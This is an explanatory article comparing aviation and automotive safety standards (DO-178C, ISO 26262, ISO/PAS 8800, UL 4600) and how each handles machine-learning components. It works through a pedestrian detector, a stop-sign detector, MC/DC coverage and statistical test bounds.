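# DO-178C, ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600: how aviation and automotive safety standards treat machine learning

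## The four standards and how each decides how much safety work is needed

Engineers follow DO-178C, ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 to show that software-controlled aircraft and road vehicles are safe enough to use. DO-178C covers aircraft software. ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside those systems. UL 4600 covers whole products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars and trucks. All four concern assurance, which is planned work that gives justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements.

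The four standards differ in the evidence they call for. DO-178C and ISO 26262 rely mainly on written requirements that engineers can trace through design, code and tests. ISO/PAS 8800 adds evidence about data and measured performance. UL 4600 centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. DO-178C and the first edition of ISO 26262 date from 2011, before neural networks spread through industry, and were meant for programs that people write line by line.

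### Issuers, editions and scope

RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, issued DO-178C in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-12C a month later. Four companion documents cover software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs), but none of them deals with machine learning. DO-178C applies after engineers working on the whole aircraft system have decided what the software must do to be safe. The software team takes those requirements as given.

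The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in November 2011 as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The current edition, from 2018, applies to series-production road vehicles except mopeds. A successor is being prepared, and a 12-week ballot on the draft of its eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope clause limits the standard to hazards that arise when a system malfunctions and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. This exclusion matters for machine learning because a trained model can run exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian. Automotive engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency.

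ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with a narrower consensus. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI element, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it for revision and in October 2026 registered the first parts of a full ISO 8800 series. One of these, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2026), will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave specific methods to later parts.

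UL Standards & Engagement, a US standards organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020. The current third edition, published in March 2023, added examples from trucking, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and prescribes no particular technology. Under the scope clause in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the vehicle drives without human supervision or any expectation that a human will intervene. The standard still covers people in other roles, such as maintenance staff.

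### What legal force they have

None of the four standards is a law, but DO-178C comes closest to working like one. An aviation authority must approve an aircraft's design before the type can enter service, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the airworthiness regulations. A method the authority accepts for showing this is called a means of compliance. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and win the agency's approval. So a company that wants to fly a neural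 network may propose its own method, but it has to persuade the authority first.

Cars are regulated differently from aircraft, and the rules differ between the European Union and the United States. In the European Union, a national authority must check a vehicle type against EU and United Nations regulations and approve it before the maker can sell it. The United States requires no such approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set performance requirements and the test conditions for checking them. ISO 26262 is voluntary in both places. A US manufacturer could ignore it and still sell cars legally, although large carmakers and their suppliers generally write it into their contracts.

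ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary too. UL 4600 allows both self-assessment and independent assessment. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has shown some interest in giving such documents a larger role. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262) and UL 4600 among the process measures the agency was considering for automated vehicles.

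### A trained model, by way of a pedestrian detector

A car may have a camera behind its windscreen and a program that must find the people in each image. Nobody knows how to write rules that pick out every pedestrian in every coat, posture and light, so engineers collect many thousands of images and have people mark the pedestrians in them. These marks are the labels, and the labelled images are the training data. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Engineers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car, where it computes an answer for each new image, a step called inference. The finished detector is a trained model.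 Its behaviour comes far more from data than from instructions, a contrast that *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) draws near the start of its analysis.

Delseny and colleagues also distinguish three sources of error in such a model, all of which apply to the detector. The chosen network may be unable to represent the ideal detector, however well engineers train it (approximation error). The training images are only a sample of what the camera will capture, so the network that performs best on them may not perform best on the road (estimation or generalisation error). The training algorithm may stop at a mediocre set of weights when better ones exist (optimisation error). None of these is a fault in the ordinary sense, such as a loose wire or a mistyped line of code.

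*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) excludes models that keep learning after installation from its analysis because they add further complexity. The detector here doesn't keep learning either, because its weights are frozen.

### Grading by severity: the design assurance level

Safety work is expensive, so engineers match the amount of it to the danger. In aviation, they grade the danger with the design assurance level (DAL), which DO-178C calls the software level. It runs from A, the most demanding, to E, and depends only on how bad the consequences would be if the function failed. Safety engineers assess those consequences for the whole aircraft, using definitions such as those in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and give the resulting level to the software team.

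| Failure condition | Typical effect | How rare it must be | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries outside the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | Extremely remote | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote | C |
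| Minor | Slightly higher crew workload | No comparable demand | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

Now mount the detector on an aircraft and point the camera at the runway. If it only alerts two pilots who are already looking out of the window, losing it makes their work slightly harder. That is a minor failure condition, and the software is level D. Suppose instead that an automatic landing system relies on the detector and nobody else is watching. Missing one person on the runway could kill that person, which is hazardous and points to level B. If the aircraft could strike a group of people, or crash after the impact, the condition is catastrophic and the software is level A. The network is the same in all these cases, down to the last weight. Only its job has changed. (A real grading would need a safety assessment of the particular aircraft; this one just shows the mechanism.)

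The DAL takes some account of human help, because the FAA's definitions of minor, major and hazardous all refer to what the flight crew can cope with. But there is no separate factor that lowers the level because the crew is trained.

### Grading by severity, exposure and controllability: the ASIL

ISO 26262 has such a discount. Its grade is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs the other way, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A sits "QM", for quality management, where ordinary good engineering is enough. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

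- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). This is the chance of being in a driving situation where a failure would be dangerous. It is not the chance of the failure.
- Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It rates whether the driver or other people involved can still avoid the harm by reacting in time.

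A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL. When none of the ratings is zero, the ASIL depends only on the sum of their digits: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, reproduces the full table.

One hazard for the pedestrian detector is that it fails and the car does not brake for someone crossing the road. Severity is S3 because the person may die. Exposure is E4 if the car spends much of its time in town. The result then depends on the third rating, controllability.

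| Who can step in | Ratings | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver who can easily brake | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | B |
| An attentive driver with less time to react | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | C |
| Nobody, or a driver who is not watching | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D |

The lower grades depend on a driver who is present, awake and watching the road. Becker and colleagues found the same jump for a lane-keeping system. They rated steering too little, which lets the car drift out of its lane, at ASIL B if the driver was engaged and ASIL D if not. They also had reasons to doubt how reliable an engaged driver would be. One study they cite found that a distracted driver needs about 700 milliseconds to respond at the wheel after a warning, and others found that attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. Steering too much was rated ASIL D whether or not the driver was engaged, so having a human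 behind the wheel does not always lower the grade.

Becker and colleagues reported that ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for vehicles that need no driver, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals. They chose C3 throughout, which seems the only defensible choice, but it means that controllability, one of the three scales, no longer distinguishes one hazard from another.

An earlier NHTSA study, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), questioned how ISO 26262 lowers a hazard's rating when a driver can control it. The study compared six standards, including DO-178C and the first edition of ISO 26262. One example was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead. On a tightly curved motorway exit, the radar may lose that car, and a rear-end collision can follow. Severity is S3, but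 exits are infrequent (E2), and ISO 26262's examples treat the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control (C0 or C1). The sum is at most 6, so a potentially fatal hazard is rated QM.

Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported the easy controllability rating, and pointed to aviation, where pilots sharing control with automation have become confused about which of them was doing what. The study acknowledges that ISO 26262 requires the worst grade across all driving situations, so the final ASIL could be higher than in this example. Even so, without good data on exposure and controllability, the cautious course is to grade on severity alone, as DO-178C does.

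### Why the numerical targets are not failure rates for software

Both industries also use numbers. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives as an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the rough division behind this figure. The goal is less than one accident per ten million hours from all the aircraft's systems together (10⁻⁷ per hour). The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour.

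For cars, the hardware part of ISO 26262 sets an ASIL D target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, the standard's term for a top-level safety requirement. At exactly that rate, a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would have four such violations a year.

These figures do not mean that level A software fails once in a billion hours, or ASIL D software once in a hundred million. Hardware fails at random because parts wear out, crack and overheat, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out. A software error is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering inputs occur. Adding a second computer that runs the same code does not protect against such an error, because both computers will fail together. DO-178C, as Van Eikema Hommes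 quotes it, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", and it does not accept software reliability models as a substitute.

Testing could not establish such a rate either. To be 95% confident of a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a team would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. The DAL and the ASIL instead set how rigorous the software work must be, including how many objectives the developers must meet, how thoroughly they test, and how independent the checkers must be. The grade describes the effort that went into finding mistakes. We can reasonably expect fewer mistakes after more effort, but no formula converts level A into a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

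The pedestrian detector fits awkwardly here because it does have an error rate that engineers can measure. Suppose it finds the pedestrian in 99.9% of test images, and the camera takes 30 images a second. With a pedestrian always in view, it would miss about 108 images an hour. That is some ten billion times the ASIL D figure, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a single missed image rarely matters when the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later. The dangerous case is a long run of misses on the same person. Misses tend to come in runs because whatever hid the person in one image, such as a dark coat or low sun, is usually still there in the next. Multiplying the single-image miss rate by itself would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a long run.

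## Traceable requirements and code coverage: DO-178C and ISO 26262

The DAL and the ASIL determine how much work a software team must do, but DO-178C and ISO 26262 require the same basic process. The team writes down what the software must do, refines these requirements in stages into code that other people can read, and tests until it has accounted for every requirement and every part of the code. ISO 26262 draws this process as a V, with requirements running down the left arm to the code and tests running up the right arm, each checking the stage opposite. The process only works if people can specify the software's behaviour in advance and read the resulting code.

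### From system requirements to object code in DO-178C

Suppose the pedestrian detector monitors a runway, and the aircraft must warn its crew when a person is on the runway. The software team uses this system requirement to write high-level requirements, such as how soon the warning must sound after the person comes into view. It then designs the software's architecture and writes low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them without further information. A compiler turns the source code into executable object code, which the aircraft's computer runs.

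Traceability means keeping a documented link between each stage and the next, in both directions. The team can follow the links down to show that it forgot no requirement, and up to show that each piece of code is there because a requirement called for it. Engineers sometimes have to add a requirement of their own, such as a limit on how many images the software stores. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the team must report it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, because they have not yet considered it.

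DO-178C breaks the process into objectives, which are results the developer has to show. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking, which the standard calls independence.

| Software level | Objectives | Of which with independence | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
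| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, meaning reviews, analyses and tests. The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D, where those for low-level requirements and source code no longer apply. A level D team must show that the software does what the high-level requirements ask, but it doesn't have to account for the detailed design.

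The last column of the table refers to code coverage. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Statement coverage is complete when every statement has run, and decision coverage when every yes/no decision has also gone both ways. Code that no test reached may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. At level A the team must also verify any object code the compiler added that doesn't trace back to the source.

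DO-178C's companion documents, DO-330 to DO-333, extend this scheme to software tools and particular techniques. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the aim was to accommodate newer techniques "without raising the bar" set by the previous edition, DO-178B.

### The graded tables of ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. It takes a similar route from requirements through architecture to small units of code, but it lists methods where DO-178C mostly states results. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), "++" marks a method as highly recommended for an ASIL and "+" as recommended, while "o" means no recommendation either way. A few rows from Part 6 show the pattern:

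| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping complexity low | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Defensive techniques, such as checking for a zero before dividing | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage (close to decision coverage) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Even a method marked "++" is not mandatory. A team may use a method outside the table if it explains how that method meets the corresponding requirement. This gives developers of neural networks some flexibility, but they must still meet the requirement, which for unit testing includes showing that the unit complies with its design specification.

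### MC/DC on a braking rule

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest of these measures. Take the rule "brake if A and (B or C)", where A means that the car is moving, B that the radar reports an obstacle, and C that the camera reports one. The whole rule is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions. Each can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough:

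| Test | A: moving | B: radar | C: camera | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

The tests TTF and FTF differ only in A but produce different outcomes, which shows that A affects the decision. TTF and TFF do the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. For a decision with N conditions, each appearing once, MC/DC needs N + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2^N. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Aviation engineers have used MC/DC for decades, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how to apply it. NASA advises its engineers to rewrite a requirement without compound conditions if they can, and to fall back on MC/DC when testing every combination is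 impractical.

The extra tests catch real mistakes. Suppose the programmer mistakenly types "A and (B or not C)". TTF and FTF both pass, even though together they run every statement and make the decision come out both true and false, which completes statement and decision coverage. TFF exposes the error because the car brakes when it should not.

MC/DC can still miss errors. Suppose the programmer writes the rule so that the car brakes when exactly one sensor reports an obstacle. All four tests pass, MC/DC is complete, and the car fails to brake when the radar and the camera both detect the pedestrian. A colleague reading that line would have a good chance of spotting the mistake. Both standards therefore combine coverage with reviews, so it is very important that people can read the code.

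### Why a neural network defeats the measure

The code that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products and, in a typical network, replaces negative results with zero, millions of times for each image. The only decision, whether a sum is below zero, has a single condition, and one image normally produces both outcomes. A few images can therefore give complete statement, decision and MC/DC coverage of the inference code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

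If every weight in the detector were replaced with a random number, the detector would be useless, but its code would be unchanged and the same few images would still cover all of it. The coverage report would be the same because what the detector has learned is in its weights, and these measures apply only to the code around them.

Traceability fails for the same reason. No engineer can point to the weights that make the detector recognise a person in a wheelchair, so that requirement cannot be traced to the implementation. Engineers also cannot work back from the weights to confirm that each one serves a requirement.

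Researchers have proposed replacements, including neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's internal units the tests activate, and a version of MC/DC adapted to networks. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest that such measures could serve the purpose of ISO 26262's coverage table. They also point out that ordinary branch coverage and MC/DC work directly on decision trees, another kind of learned model, so the problem isn't common to all machine learning. The new measures depend on the network's weights, but their results are harder to interpret. A line of code that never runs can reveal a missing requirement, while it is much less clear what an engineer should conclude from a neuron that never activates.

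### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that machine learning affected two of the first edition's ten parts, the hazard analysis in Part 3 and the software development in Part 6. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a learned component, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. The rest carried over, unchanged or with some adaptation. Testing at boundary values needs no change because the tester doesn't have to see inside the unit. Fault injection also works, for instance by altering weights at random. A code walk-through needs adapting because a reviewer cannot tell from a network's weights how it produces its output.

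The 60% figure is generous for the most dangerous functions, because most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged belonged to the lower ASILs. Salay and colleagues also assumed that learned components would be part of an architecture that people had designed and programmed. They advised against using one network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands, because such a system has no separate units to assess.

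Salay and Czarnecki then studied Part 6 requirement by requirement and counted 83 methods. They worked out how many verification and testing methods would remain usable without a full specification, and how many without an implementation that people can interpret. They counted highly recommended methods double and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
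|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that case, but any method that still applies there must also apply in each of the milder cases in the table. So at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply. These percentages are weighted counts and don't measure how much each method contributes to safety.

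The missing specification may be the harder of the two problems, because it comes from the task and would remain even if researchers could interpret neural networks. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but people in wheelchairs don't fit that description. Salay and Czarnecki propose specifying as much as possible (a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, for instance) and writing separate requirements for the data. They would also allow machine learning only where nobody can specify the function completely. Conventional sensors and programs could then still be used to detect any obstacle within ten metres.

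They also found a conflict in unit testing. Under ISO 26262, developers should treat every failed test as serious, at every ASIL, because they can correct a known software error. A trained model nearly always fails some of its tests. Developers can retrain it, but it may then make different mistakes elsewhere.

### Aviation's diagnosis, and an attempt at level D

A few years later, a joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, compared their existing software, hardware and system standards with the methods developers typically use to build learned systems. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), assesses whether those standards and methods are compatible and outlines what a new standard would need. Dmitriev and colleagues say it identifies gaps and possible remedies but gives no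 detail on individual objectives. The committee went on to draft a separate standard, ED-324, and the car industry responded with ISO/PAS 8800.

Dmitriev and colleagues instead asked whether a learned component could meet DO-178C as it stands. They chose level D and worked through each objective in turn. In their scheme, engineers train the network during system design and give the finished model to the software team before software development begins. DO-331, the companion document on model-based development, allows a design model to serve as the low-level requirements, and a network is precise enough for this because it consists of simple arithmetic. The written requirements that guided the training then count as the high-level requirements.

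The arrangement works because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so nobody has to review the weights or trace them to anything. Only nine of the 43 verification objectives apply at that level. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that ordinary reviews and tests can meet seven of them and that the other two don't arise in their scheme. One of those concerns parameter files, which DO-178C allows for things like configuration tables. Storing the weights in such a file would require verifying all the behaviour that results from them, which the researchers consider impossible for a large network.

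The argument looks sound on the standard's own terms, and it would cover a runway detector that only gives two attentive pilots an extra alert, but not one that an automatic landing system relies on. The scheme places everything that people cannot read in the low-level requirements, and DO-178C sets objectives for those only at level C and above. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that testing the model does not solve the traceability and coverage problems.

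### Is a frozen network just ordinary software?

One could argue that this overstates the difference between neural networks and conventional software. Once engineers freeze the weights, the network is a short program with a long list of constants. It returns the same answer whenever the image and the order of arithmetic are the same.

This is true, and it means that many objectives can still be met. Dmitriev and colleagues found that 21 of the 71 objectives, those for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority, can be met at any level. Determinism also helps with the later steps of the chain. Engineers can take the trained network as given and check that the source code computes it correctly, that the object code gives the same results on the aircraft's computer, and that the program fits in memory and finishes in time. Timing may be easier to check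 than usual, because a typical network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image.

The reply does not help with the earlier step of showing that the trained network satisfies the high-level requirements. Determinism guarantees the same answer for the same image, but on the road the camera almost never captures the same image twice. Even a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10^24,000 possible versions. Ordinary software can have just as many possible inputs, but a tester can read its conditions and group the inputs that the code handles in the same way. The braking rule has only eight combinations of conditions, however many readings the sensors produce. Nobody can work out such groups by reading a network's weights, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about the next. The objectives on the accuracy, consistency and traceability of low-level requirements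 remain out of reach, as does any coverage measure that is supposed to reveal unintended behaviour.

### What the two standards have in common, and why

The introductions to both ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) and the 2018 edition document the standard's descent from IEC 61508.

The link with aviation is harder to establish. DO-178B required MC/DC for level A software from 1992, and ISO 26262 listed the same measure in 2011. The dates and matching definitions make borrowing plausible. But ISO's introductions name only IEC 61508 as the source, and that standard also grades coverage, according to Qt, a software company, so the measures could have reached the car industry through IEC 61508. The committee histories are inconclusive. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee, approved in December 2004, was to modify DO-178B, while ISO's road vehicle committee adapted IEC 61508.

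The aviation and automotive standards also treat software tools similarly, again without a documented link. DO-330 in aviation and the clause on confidence in software tools in Part 8 of ISO 26262 both address the danger that a faulty tool inserts an error into the software or fails to detect one. A training program is an awkward case for either, because it effectively determines the detector's behaviour. Engineers could show that it adjusts the weights exactly as designed and still not know whether the resulting detector finds pedestrians.

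### Whether either text is changing for machine learning

DO-178C itself is not being revised for machine learning. The joint committee for aviation software standards is SC-240 at RTCA and WG-117 at EUROCAE. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) assigned it a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, a report on service history and a report on future work, but no deliverable on machine learning. In 2025 the committee agreed to reopen the documents on tools and supporting information, with new versions expected in 2029, and the model-based supplement, DO-331, with a new version expected in 2030. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* does not list DO-178C among the documents being reopened. Dmitriev and colleagues based their level D argument on DO-331, so its revision could extend or rule out their approach. Another EUROCAE group, WG-127, is writing a standard for lower-risk aviation software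 and wants it to accommodate AI.

The prospects for ISO 26262 are less clear. In January 2024, nine months before the project for the new Part 6 began, UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning. In July 2026, the consultancy Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning among the gaps that the committees needed to address. Its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) also reported about 300 comments on Part 6 and expected publication in the second quarter of 2028. The second working draft of Part 7, described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, keeps the exclusion of nominal performance. If that exclusion survives, functional insufficiencies would remain outside the standard even if Part 6 included rules for neural networks.

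## Evidence from data and performance: ISO/PAS 8800 and aviation's draft ED-324

Because ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, it does not cover accidents in which nothing breaks. One happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the self-driving system was operating normally at the time, with no fault messages.

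NTSB investigators found from the car's data that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

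A fault is a departure from the design, such as a dead sensor or a line of code that contradicts its requirement. The Tempe car had functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in specification or performance that can cause harm even without a fault. Its software made no allowance for people away from crosswalks, which was a weakness in specification, and it kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, which was a weakness in performance.

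### How ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 deal with functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448 brought this idea into automotive standards, first as a preliminary document in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for functional insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions, such as someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, that turn them into dangerous behaviour. They also have the much harder task of finding dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

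According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. Hazard analysis is still done under the older standards, so a team already has its safety requirements when it starts on ISO/PAS 8800.

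The committee thought it impossible to write detailed requirements for every use of AI while the technology was changing so fast. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore focuses on how each project should build its own argument that its AI is safe.

### The life cycle, applied to a stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, works through one example, a neural network that finds road signs in a self-driving vehicle's camera images. Each phase produces documents or components, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls work products.

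| Phase | Main work products |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies and where they occur |
| Design | Architecture, development process, the implemented component |
| Data | Dataset life cycle, dataset requirements, safety analyses of the data |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated AI system, validation report |

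The team first defines the inputs that the network must handle. This includes stating the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system should work. An analysis of the whole vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. The team turns that figure into requirements for single images, or frames. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the vehicle's path, and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections, apparently to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would still allow 18 false signs a minute, so later parts of the system have to filter them out.

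Converting a requirement on signs into one on frames needs care, because detectors that meet the same 95% per-frame requirement can miss very different numbers of signs. If a detector misses a random 5% of frames, it will almost never miss a whole sign, because it gets many chances at each one. But a detector can also meet the requirement while missing one sign in twenty in every frame.

In the design phase, the team must justify its choice of technology and architecture. A pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The team starts from a network already trained for an autonomous truck and logs its decisions. The team also replaces the three requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score rises when the detector finds more of the signs, raises fewer false alarms and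 draws its boxes more accurately.

A single score is convenient for training but can hide a failure. A detector that draws accurate boxes around 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90, which passes even though the detector falls short of the 95% detection requirement. Hawkins requires the team to justify that the threshold satisfies the original requirements. The threshold alone cannot do that here, so the team would have to check the detection rate separately.

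ISO/PAS 8800 also requires traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements. Engineers who cannot trace a requirement to particular weights can at least trace it to the images that should teach it. The example sets requirements under four headings:

- Relevance: the images must resemble what the vehicle's own camera will see, and the signs must be ones found on UK roads.
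- Accuracy: each hand-drawn box must contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it.
- Balance: each type of sign must have the same number of samples.
- Completeness: the data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The team has about 52,000 images with 43 types of sign, all from German roads. It removes signs that the UK doesn't use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and adds synthetic rain where real examples are scarce. Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. The conditions to cover are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Just one image of each of the 43 types in every combination would take more than 74,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, but the real images would still be spread very thinly across the rest.

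People who had no part in development then build a separate dataset for verification. They add extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in poor light. In the example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The test compares the network only with the 0.90 threshold, although the stated aim was to show that it is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The team must report any part of the input space where the network falls short, so that the vehicle's designers can respond, for instance by forbidding driving in thicker fog.

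Validation checks that the safety requirements are still met once the AI system is installed in the larger system. As the work proceeds, the team assembles the results into an assurance argument, much like the safety case at the centre of UL 4600. Once the system is released, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for field data collection, regular re-evaluation of the argument, and new validation and approval whenever engineers retrain the model.

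### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a detector passes all *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

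If a model processes 3,000 test images without a failure, the result supports a claim that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. A single failure raises that bound to about 0.16%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million would require three million independent images without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are right and that nobody used the test images to train or choose the model. The second condition is easy to break. In Hawkins's example, the team trains many candidate networks and picks one by its results on internal test data. Those results are probably partly due to luck, which is a good reason to require a separate verification set.

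Independence is harder to achieve because images from one video clip show nearly the same scene, so 30 of them carry much less information than 30 unrelated images. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per clip and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. The correction is only approximate here, but the reduction is large.

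| What the 3,000 clean images are | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unrelated scenes | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 clips of 30 images, correlation 0.5 | About 190 | About 1.5% |
| 100 clips of 30 images, correlation 1 | 100 | 3% |

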